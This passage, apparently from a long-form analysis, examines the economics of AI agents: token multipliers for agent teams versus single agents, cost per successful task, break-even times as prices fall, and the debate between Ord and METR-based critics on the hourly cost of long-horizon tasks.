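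Several later accounts compare a team with a single agent, which is the more useful comparison for someone who already runs agents. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports Anthropic's newer guidance. MindStudio's *Why Claude Code Sub-Agents Cost 7x More Tokens* cites the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares several ways of organising a team, but its figures appear to be for turns (rounds in which a model works and responds) rather than tokens.

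| Comparison | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Team and single agent, on the typical jobs of each | Anthropic's 2025 figures, as Epoch AI restates them | 3.75 |
| Team and single agent, on equivalent tasks | Coleman | 3 to 10 |
| Claude Code team in plan mode and a standard session | MindStudio | About 7 |
| Team under a central coordinator and single agent | *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | 3.85, in turns |
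| Team with a coordinator and direct contact between members | *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | 6.15, in turns |

The range from 3 to 10 is the best starting point because it comes from comparing equivalent tasks and most of the other figures fall inside it. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five rows trace to Anthropic.

The multiplier also depends on when the team divides its work. *RoboTeam* (2026) tests language-model agents that control groups of robot arms, including an adaptive system that creates helpers only when there is work to share. A fixed hierarchy used 1.9 times as many tokens as the adaptive system, and a team without a leader used 1.7 times as many. A single agent took 1.6 times as long in total as the adaptive system. On tasks that both finished, the fixed hierarchy was about 1.3 times as fast as the adaptive system in the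 median case. A buyer who can wait longer may therefore save nearly half of the hierarchy's tokens.

In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs averaged 121,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs. But the two groups of runs dealt with different queries, so the result doesn't mean that switching to a team would halve token use. The figure of 15, which shows teams using more tokens, has the same flaw.

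### How far out a forecast can be

The firm with 400 agent jobs a month at $2.01 each spends about $800 a month. If it gave the same jobs to a team of agents that used the same mix of token types, the published range implies that its monthly bill would be between $2,400 and $8,000. That may be precise enough for the firm to decide whether to use a team. If it isn't, the firm has to narrow the range, and the obvious ways of doing so work badly.

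One way to estimate how many tokens a task will take is to ask an expert how hard it is. Professional developers had rated the SWE-bench problems by how long a person would need to solve them. Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with the agents' token use and found a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. On about 7 per cent of the problems rated at under fifteen minutes, the agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

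Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and predict its own token use, the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on predicting a job as on doing it, although GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 per cent as much.

A trial run works far better. Smékal ran the Kimi K3 agent 2,700 times, with twelve descriptions of each bug, three levels of effort and fifteen repeats of every combination. From four of the bugs he learned how expensive each combination usually was relative to the others. For the fifth he paid for one cheap run, the probe, and scaled everything else from it:

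forecast = cost of the probe × (usual cost of the planned setting ÷ usual cost of the probe's setting)

For example, if the probe costs $0.11 on low effort, and earlier bugs cost 4.8 times as much on the highest effort, the forecast for the highest effort is $0.53. Smékal repeated the exercise with each bug in turn as the unknown one:

| Probe runs | Cost of the probes | Median error | Budget that covers 90 per cent of settings |
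|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | – |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 1.9 times the forecast |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 1.8 times the forecast |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 1.7 times the forecast |

The first probe accounts for most of the improvement. In the example, a firm that wanted a 90 per cent chance of setting aside enough money would budget about $1.00 for a forecast of $0.53. Without a probe, the costs of four bugs were almost useless for predicting the cost of the fifth, because the median cost per bug ranged from $0.11 to $1.16.

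The errors would probably be larger in most real work. Smékal tested one model on five bugs, and the agent fixed four of them in at least 98 per cent of runs. Agents use more tokens on problems they can't solve, because they keep trying. Bai and colleagues compared the problems that every model solved with those that every model failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failures, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A trial on easy jobs will therefore underestimate the tokens needed for hard ones, by an amount that depends on the model.

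The cost of a task also depends on how the user describes it. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short statement of what the user wants, the average cost rose by about 30 per cent, with a rise of 13 per cent on one bug and 115 per cent on another. A company that estimates its bill from a pilot in which an engineer writes careful instructions will therefore guess too low if the rest of the staff write one line.

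Some of the variation is chance. When Bai and colleagues ran the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many, on average, as the run that used the fewest. The often-quoted 30-fold difference from their study is an extreme. Smékal's repeats typically varied by a factor of 1.34 either way, which implies a similar gap of about 1.8-fold across four runs. Over many jobs, this variation mostly cancels out, and the average of 100 repeats should vary by only about 3 per cent. An error in the multiplier doesn't cancel out, because it affects every job in the same direction.

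A firm should therefore focus on measuring the multiplier with its own work. Anthropic advises companies to start Claude Code with a small pilot group and use the group's spending as a baseline before a wider rollout. For the firm with 400 jobs, ten trial jobs with a rough version of the team would cost $200 even at the top of the range. The trial jobs should be a random sample of the real jobs, including some that fail.

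### Two large runs

A project that keeps many agents busy for weeks is harder to sample because the later work differs from the earlier work, so published runs are the closest thing to a baseline. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a run at Anthropic in early 2026, in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a larger run at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, in which agents built a web browser.

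| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds at a time |
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week |
| Tokens | 2 billion input, 140 million output | "Trillions" |
| Bill | Just under $20,000 | Not published |
| Result | 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel | Over 1 million lines of code |

Carlini's agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions, so a session averaged about 1.1 million tokens and $10. Each line of the finished compiler cost about 20 cents and took 1,400 output tokens, far more than the line itself contains. The other tokens went into reasoning, tests and code that the agents later replaced. Anyone who estimates a project from the expected length of the final product needs to add tokens for this work.

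The compiler is incomplete. It still relies on GCC, a long-established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults, but new features kept breaking existing ones. The $20,000 is therefore a lower limit on what a finished compiler would have cost with that model. It also excludes Carlini's time, most of which went into designing the tests and the agents' environment.

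Doubling the number of agents also doesn't necessarily double the work done. When Carlini's agents reached the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they all spent tokens on the same repair until he found a way to divide the task. In an early design at Cursor, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting for access to a shared file. Cursor later assigned planning and execution to separate agents, which solved most of the problem. Waiting delays a project but may use few tokens, while duplicated work uses them at the full rate.

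Even the basic figures for the browser are vague. Lin writes of hundreds of agents running at once, while *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes "thousands of parallel agents". The "trillions of tokens" in Lin's article may include the other long projects it covers. If the browser took one trillion tokens, it used about a million per line of code, nearly fifty times as many as the compiler.

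Part of that gap may come from differences in how Carlini and Cursor counted tokens. At Claude Opus 5's rates of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, Carlini's totals would cost $13,500, well short of his bill. Another 13 billion tokens read from the cache, at $0.50 per million, would make up the difference. His 2 billion input tokens therefore probably leave out cached ones, while Cursor's trillions probably include them.

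The choice makes a large difference to any estimate of Cursor's bill. The agent job priced earlier cost $0.90 per million tokens, counting cached tokens, and at that rate a trillion tokens would cost $900,000. Dividing Carlini's bill by his published token total gives $9.35 per million, and at that rate a trillion tokens would cost over $9 million. The lower figure is more plausible, but Cursor used other models at other rates, so its actual bill may differ from both.

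## Working out whether a finished task got cheaper

Multiplying a token count by the right prices gives the cost of one attempt at a task. Some attempts fail, so a finished task usually costs more than one attempt. A design that uses more tokens can therefore cost less per finished task, but only if it fails much less often.

### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined price and reliability in one figure, the expected cost of getting one correct result:

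cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

The formula assumes that the buyer keeps trying until an attempt works. Let C be the cost of an attempt, R its chance of success and V the expected total cost. The buyer pays C once, and with probability 1 − R is back at the start with V still to pay:

V = C + (1 − R) × V, so V = C ÷ R

For example, if the $2.01 agent job succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a finished job costs $2.51.

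If a team of agents costs 3.75 times as much per attempt as a single agent, it must succeed 3.75 times as often to match the single agent's cost per success. That is impossible once the single agent succeeds more than about 27 per cent of the time. For most jobs that a single agent already does fairly well, a team therefore has to be justified by something other than savings, such as speed or better work.

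*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5 mini, a single agent solved 29.6 per cent of the tasks, while a small team solved 34.1 per cent with about twice the output tokens. The small team therefore used about 74 per cent more output tokens per solved task. The largest team used more tokens than the small one and solved only 31.5 per cent.

Erol and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. On six sets of questions, three or four votes never lowered the best available cost per correct answer. Three votes cost three times as much as one answer, so accuracy would have to more than triple to lower that cost, which is impossible if it starts above a third. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer cut the cost by about 25 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but made little or no difference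 elsewhere.

New models helped far more. Erol and colleagues found that between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on a set of competition mathematics problems (roughly a 25-fold fall per year) and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME problems (roughly 3-fold). The fitted curves level off at a floor, so these rates apply only to the part of the cost above it.

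### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Suppose an agent always completes 80 per cent of a firm's jobs and never completes the rest. The formula gives an average cost of $2.51 per success, but the firm could retry the remaining jobs forever without completing any. Erol and colleagues calculate the cost per success separately for each problem, so a problem that no model can solve has an infinite cost instead of being averaged with the others.

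Switching to a different design after a failure may not help much either. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a single agent and a team of agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,175 questions that each require linking four facts. The team correctly answered 29 per cent of all the questions but only 9 per cent of those the single agent got wrong. A firm that passed the single agent's failures to the team and expected it to answer 29 per cent of them correctly would pay about three times its forecast for each correct answer.

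A buyer also has to notice a failure before retrying. Software tests catch many bugs automatically, but nothing comparable catches a wrong promise to a customer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service, where the official airline score mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. In one airline run, agents passed 80.7 per cent of the conversations, but a language model judge flagged about a tenth of those passes for possible breaches of policy. If every flag was correct, the true success rate was about 73 per cent and each success cost 11 per cent more than it seemed. In a run with a weaker agent, the judge flagged 15 per cent of the passes.

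If nobody catches the failures, the firm pays for one attempt per job and then bears the loss from the bad ones:

expected cost per job = cost of one attempt + (chance of failure × loss from a failure)

Suppose a single agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time at $2.01 per job, and a team succeeds 95 per cent of the time at $7.54 per job. The team costs $5.53 more per job and prevents 15 failures in every 100 jobs, so it is worth the money if an unnoticed failure costs more than about $37.

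Checking the work costs money too. If someone checks every attempt, the cost per success becomes:

(cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ chance of success

Without checks, a success costs $2.51 with the single agent and $7.93 with the team. If each check takes $30 of somebody's time, the single agent's cost rises to $40.01 and the team's to $39.51, which makes the team slightly cheaper. Most of that cost is the person's time, so a tenfold cut in token prices would lower the single agent's figure by only 6 per cent, to $37.75.

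### How long until a team costs what one agent costs now

A firm that finds a team too expensive today may want to know when falling prices will bring it within the present budget. Let m be the number of times more the team costs than the simpler design, and let prices fall r-fold a year. After t years, the team costs m ÷ rᵗ times what the simpler design costs today. The two are equal when rᵗ = m, which gives the break-even time:

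t = ln(m) ÷ ln(r)

By Anthropic's figures, a team of agents uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat and 3.75 times (15 ÷ 4) as many as a single agent. If the mix of token types and models stays the same, cost rises by the same factors.

| Change | Multiplier | Prices fall 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent to a team | 3.75 | 7 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
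| Chat to a team | 15 | 14 months | 20 months | 5.1 years |

The slowest rate is Zhu's estimate for average list prices at a given capability. The assumed rate affects the wait more than the exact multiplier does. Doubling the multiplier adds less than four months to the wait at the tenfold rate, but a buyer who expects prices to fall tenfold waits over four times as long as expected if they fall only 1.7-fold.

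The multiplier has to be a ratio of costs, because a ratio of total tokens can make the more expensive design look cheaper. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) reports on a tool that works out why software tests failed. Over 60 runs of each design, a team of agents cost about twice as much per run as a single agent, although the single agent used more tokens in total, mainly cached input.

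If the two designs also differ in reliability, the multiplier should be the ratio of their costs per success. A team that costs 3.75 times as much per attempt but raises the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent has a multiplier of 2.5. At the tenfold rate, it breaks even after about five months instead of seven.

These times apply only to a buyer who stays at today's level of ability and keeps switching to the cheapest model that provides it. For a buyer who always moves to the newest frontier model at a constant price, r is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the buyer never breaks even. The table below shows the $2.01 job for both buyers, assuming that prices fall tenfold a year for the first and that token use stays constant for both.

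| | Today | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, today's ability | $2.01 | $0.52 | $0.14 |
| Team, today's ability | $7.54 | $1.97 | $0.51 |
| One agent, newest model | $2.01 | $2.01 | $2.01 |
| Team, newest model | $7.54 | $7.54 | $7.54 |

Frontier prices have fallen by a third in five years, and at that pace it would take about 16 years for a team to cost what the single agent costs now. Choosing a small model from the newest family doesn't always save much either. In November 2026, Willison observed that Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model was priced not far below the much larger models in that family.

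As a compromise, a firm could also run the lead agent on the newest model and the workers on an older one that gets cheaper. Suppose the lead agent accounts for a fifth of the team's cost and only the workers' price falls tenfold a year. Moving from one agent to a team then breaks even after 13 months instead of 7. Moving from a chat to a team never breaks even, because the lead agent alone costs three times as much as the chat. The strong model may also be more useful for the workers than for the lead agent. In a web-research test, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong lead agent.

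### What GPT-5.5 cost the people who switched

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it charged twice as much per token as for GPT-5.4, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but said that the new model wrote shorter answers. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, used OpenRouter's billing records to estimate the net effect of upgrading on buyers' costs.

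Summerville followed switchers, people who sent most of their requests to GPT-5.4 before the launch and to GPT-5.5 after it, so that differences between the two models' customers and their work wouldn't be mistaken for differences between the models. He compared the switchers' requests from 21 to 23 April with those from 25 to 28 April, leaving out launch day. He also grouped the requests by prompt length and counted tokens the same way for both models.

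| Prompt length in tokens | Change in median answer length | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

The net increase was therefore between 49 and 92 per cent, less than the doubling in list prices. Summerville attributes the smaller increases on long prompts to shorter answers, but typical answers were too short for this to have had much effect. In the group from 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median GPT-5.4 answer had 188 tokens and cost about $0.003, while even the shortest request cost nearly $0.04 at the group's average price. Making the answer 28 per cent shorter would cut the cost of that request by about 2 per cent.

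A larger share of cached input after the switch would explain the figures better. GPT-5.4 users in that group paid an average of $0.74 per million tokens, far below the $2.50 rate for fresh input, so most of their input must have come from the cache. A few very long answers, which a median doesn't show, could also have contributed. If the cached rate doubled along with the other two, the price of a fixed mix of tokens doubled.

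The cohort design also has limits. The sample excludes people who stayed with the old model because they found GPT-5.5 too expensive. The second period included a weekend, when people may do different work, and it began the day after launch, when some users were probably still experimenting.

Summerville measured the cost per token, which doesn't account for the fact that a better model can finish more jobs. If an attempt takes the same number of tokens with both models, GPT-5.5 has to succeed at least 1.49 times as often as GPT-5.4 to lower the cost per success. It can't do that on jobs that GPT-5.4 completed more than two thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 could still be cheaper for those jobs if it needed fewer steps, but the billing comparison doesn't track jobs from start to finish.

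### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of a single agent and a team of agents by the same factor. The choice between them therefore depends on what each can do with the same budget, but in many published comparisons the team has a larger budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of teams of AI agents. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single model that answered once, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 71.5 per cent for a debate among five agents and 74.7 per cent for a simple vote over five answers. The vote was also cheaper, because the debate began with the same five answers and then continued.

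The number of separate answers that a debate's tokens would buy can be surprisingly large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for K agents that debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages, where r is now the share of output in the tokens of a single answer:

equivalent answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

The first term counts the agents' turns, and the second counts the tokens they use to read one another's messages. With five agents, two rounds and r equal to one half, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote over 20 answers.

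The broadest comparison of agents that use tools comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team. The share of tasks completed was:

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
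|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined the results. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so it used up its budget on messages.

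Even the result on financial analysis may not mean that teams are cheaper. Kim and colleagues matched the designs on average reasoning tokens and maximum steps. Yet they also report that teams with a coordinator had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, with almost the same overall success rate, so the two designs can't have used the same total number of tokens. If the costs on financial analysis were equal, the best team lowered the cost per success by 45 per cent. But these teams took 3.85 times as many turns, and if costs rose in proportion, each success cost slightly more than twice as much.

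Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb from their data that adding agents tends to help only when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule correctly predicted the result in 15 of 16 further comparisons on software repair and command-line work. Each comparison used only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues present the rule as a practical guide, not a universal law.

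Yang and Shi tested the rule on about 7,950 conversations in their customer-service simulation. They used a team of three agents, one to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on policy. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent run. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average loss of about 28 percentage points. In two of the comparisons, the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time, so under the rule, the team should have done better, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the typical output tokens.

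Part of that loss came from the team's design. The planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planning agent's change requests exactly as written. A team without this fault would probably lose by less. The tied case also became a 10-point win when a different model simulated the customer, so the simulation affects the result.

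Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason why a single agent should do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. If I measures how much information one thing carries about another, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Summarising a text can't add information about the answer, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models aren't ideal, so a team may help when a single agent loses track of what matters in a long or confusing text.

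Tran and Kiela's experiments support both parts of the argument. When a single agent and five kinds of team had the same limit on reasoning tokens, the single agent did best, or statistically tied with the best team, at every limit above 100 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it averaged 41.8 per cent correct, against 38.8 per cent for the best team. At 10,000 tokens the averages were 42.6 and 42.3 per cent. The researchers then replaced some of the text's tokens with random ones. The single agent still did better with 30 per cent replaced, but with 70 per cent replaced, a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better.

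The quality of the team's design also matters. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design teams of agents automatically. A vote over five answers from one model usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which teams made significant gains with two of the strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

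Jwalapuram and colleagues then created a task that should suit teams. Given tables of share prices and several investors' trades, the system had to find when each investor could reach a profit target and who got there first. The automatically designed teams still did worse than the vote. A team designed by hand gave better results for its cost than the vote, except when it ran on the older GPT-4o. In that design, ordinary code gave each investor's calculation to separate agents and compared the results at the end, so the agents used no tokens on coordination. A firm whose work divides as cleanly has good reason to test a team against a single agent with the same budget for retries or votes.

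## Checking the cost of the hardest tasks

Agents can finish much longer jobs than they could a year ago. Models may have improved, or users may be spending more on each job. The difference matters because a model that can do a week's work is of little use to a firm if its tokens cost more than the week's wages.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known evidence on longer jobs comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve shows a 50 per cent chance of success. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so a two-hour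 horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a human working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. Individual estimates of horizons this long are rough. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

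METR looks for the best performance a model can reach, with little regard for cost, so its trend alone can't show whether the longer tasks are affordable.

### Ord's hourly costs

In December 2025 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much of the trend came from extra spending. By his figures, over the seven years of METR's chart, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset part of this growth, but few people had asked how much. Ord proposed this measure:

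hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50 per cent horizon ÷ length of that horizon in human hours

If horizons and task costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model to answer the question, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a METR chart of the horizon each model reaches as spending per task rises. Both axes are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve marks its "sweet spot", where the model does an hour of human work at the lowest cost. Past that point, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord placed the "saturation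 point" where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10 per cent more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent.

On the same chart, a human software engineer costs at best $120 an hour. Ord read off these hourly costs for three of the models:

| Model | At a cheap point | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the final plateau) |
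| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

At $350 an hour, a 90-minute task costs $525 with o3 and $180 with the engineer, and o3 fails half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't continue, and practical use of agents will fall further behind it.

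Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the analysis. METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of the older o1, so the highest figures may be several times too high. Some curves jump at the end because certain models submitted their answers only at the last moment, which makes the plateau hard to locate. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, showed the same correlation but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

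### A reply based on individual runs

A 2026 reply to Ord on the discussion forum LessWrong came to the opposite conclusion. It used METR's public records of individual runs to calculate the token cost of each successful run as a share of the cost of having a person do the same task. For each model, it took the median share among solved tasks whose length was within about a quarter of the model's horizon. This median was about 3 per cent for current frontier models, and it had not risen from one model to the next, although horizons had grown from minutes to hours.

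A few very long and very expensive successes could still be pushing the horizon upwards without showing in the average. To check, the author compared the short and long tasks that each model solved. The longer ones did not have higher ratios; if anything, the ratio fell with length. The author attributes this mainly to selection, because the few long tasks that a model can solve are probably the cheap ones.

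The last test puts a limit on spending. For each task length, the author estimated how likely a model is to solve the task and how likely a solution is to cost less than a set fraction of the human price:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

The model's affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product reaches 50 per cent. The author tried caps from a quarter of the human cost down to 1/32. The lowest cap would be $3.75 per hour of human work at Ord's wage. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap, about as fast as with no cap.

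| | Ord | LessWrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A METR chart with a few models up to GPT-5 | METR's records of runs, with more and newer models |
| What counts as the cost | The spending limit per task that a horizon requires | Tokens used in each successful run |
| Token prices | Estimated from o1 for o3 and GPT-5 | Average of each model's input and output prices on OpenRouter |
| Comparison | Cost divided by the model's horizon | Cost divided by the human cost of the same task |
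| Finding | Hourly cost rises with the horizon and can exceed a wage | About 3 per cent of the human cost, with no rise |

Most of the conflict comes from what each of them counts as the cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, yet Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 per task to give GPT-5 a horizon in that range. This is because METR fits the horizon to tasks of every length. A higher limit lets the model finish some four-hour tasks, and those successes raise the whole curve, so it crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Ord's method then in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across the models in the reply, this kind of calculation overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also produce a false trend.

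The reply has the better method for estimating the cost of a solved task, but it still has gaps. The author had only total token counts and assumed that half were input and half output. Agents mostly use cheap cached input, so this could overstate their costs, although the estimates roughly matched the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. METR also ran different models with different surrounding software. Finally, a firm's total bill depends on the average cost per run, which a few expensive runs can raise well above the median.

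Neither analysis shows how much the unsolved tasks would cost. If a model solves half of the two-hour tasks, those may be the cheaper half. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 and changed it little for most other models, but the cost of a failed run doesn't show how much more a success would have cost. However, the next model often solves tasks that were too hard for the previous one. If those tasks were inherently expensive, the ratio should have risen as horizons grew, and it did not.

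The models have improved, and people also spend more on each task. At 3 per cent of a $120 hourly wage, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and a 16-hour task costs about $58. If the horizon doubles every three months, it grows from one hour to 16 in a year. The cost of running a model on a task at the horizon rises 16-fold in that year, and the cost of hiring an engineer for the task rises by the same factor. Gains that are just as fast when AI spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost can't come mainly from spending more on AI for each hour the task would take a human.

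The 3 per cent figure depends on the human times as well as the tokens. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of that size could put the cost ratio as low as 1.3 per cent or as high as 7 per cent. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, which would make the true ratio higher. The wage matters just as much. If a firm can hire someone at a quarter of the assumed wage to do the work in the same time, the ratio is 12 per cent.

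### How long a new ability stays expensive

Ord also gave a reason to expect high costs to last. He estimated that developers must increase reinforcement learning, which they use to train agents, by a factor of 10,000 to match the gain from using 100 times as much computing when the model runs. He based this on OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics problems. Using 100 times as much computing at run time raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much training raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. If developers rely on longer runs for progress, customers pay for the extra computing on every task.

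Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this cost burden may be temporary. Ord's analysis covered only models that were the best available at release, so his figures show what an ability costs when it is new, not how quickly it gets cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI model that can do it, the same job would cost $2,000 after two years at the slower rate and $500 at the faster one. Epoch AI also considered the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods have probably raised the returns since.

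At these rates, even Ord's highest figure gives a fairly short wait. The $350 hourly cost of o3 is 2.9 times the engineer's $120 and would fall to $120 in about six to eight months. Ord expected buyers to have to wait for costs to come down, but his more worrying prediction was that the wait would keep growing. For that to happen, each new ability would have to start at a higher multiple of the human cost than the last, and the run-by-run data show no such rise. If the starting multiple did double every year while costs fell tenfold, the wait would grow by three to four months each year.

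Epoch AI itself has doubts about the rate of price decline, because much of it comes from small models trained to imitate large ones, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Models below a certain size also probably can't be capable general agents. An employer who expects a new ability to become 100 times cheaper in two years should therefore test the smaller model on real jobs before ending the old arrangement.

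### The budget at which people become the better buy

Time horizons are measured on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much valuable work can't be scored this way. For example, a programmer can always make a system a little faster. For such work, METR proposed in July 2026 an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The budget covers the agent's tokens and the computers on which it runs experiments.

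METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most active contributors estimated that six of their improvements took 142 hours in total, for a combined gain of 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every improvement, then corrected those estimates using the contributors' figures. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

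Six models then worked alone from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 and five days. METR repeated the timing of their solutions many times to separate real gains from noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found nothing, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The table shows the two strongest models, with METR's alternative assumptions about what a person would cost:

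| | Final gain | Horizon if a person needs $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

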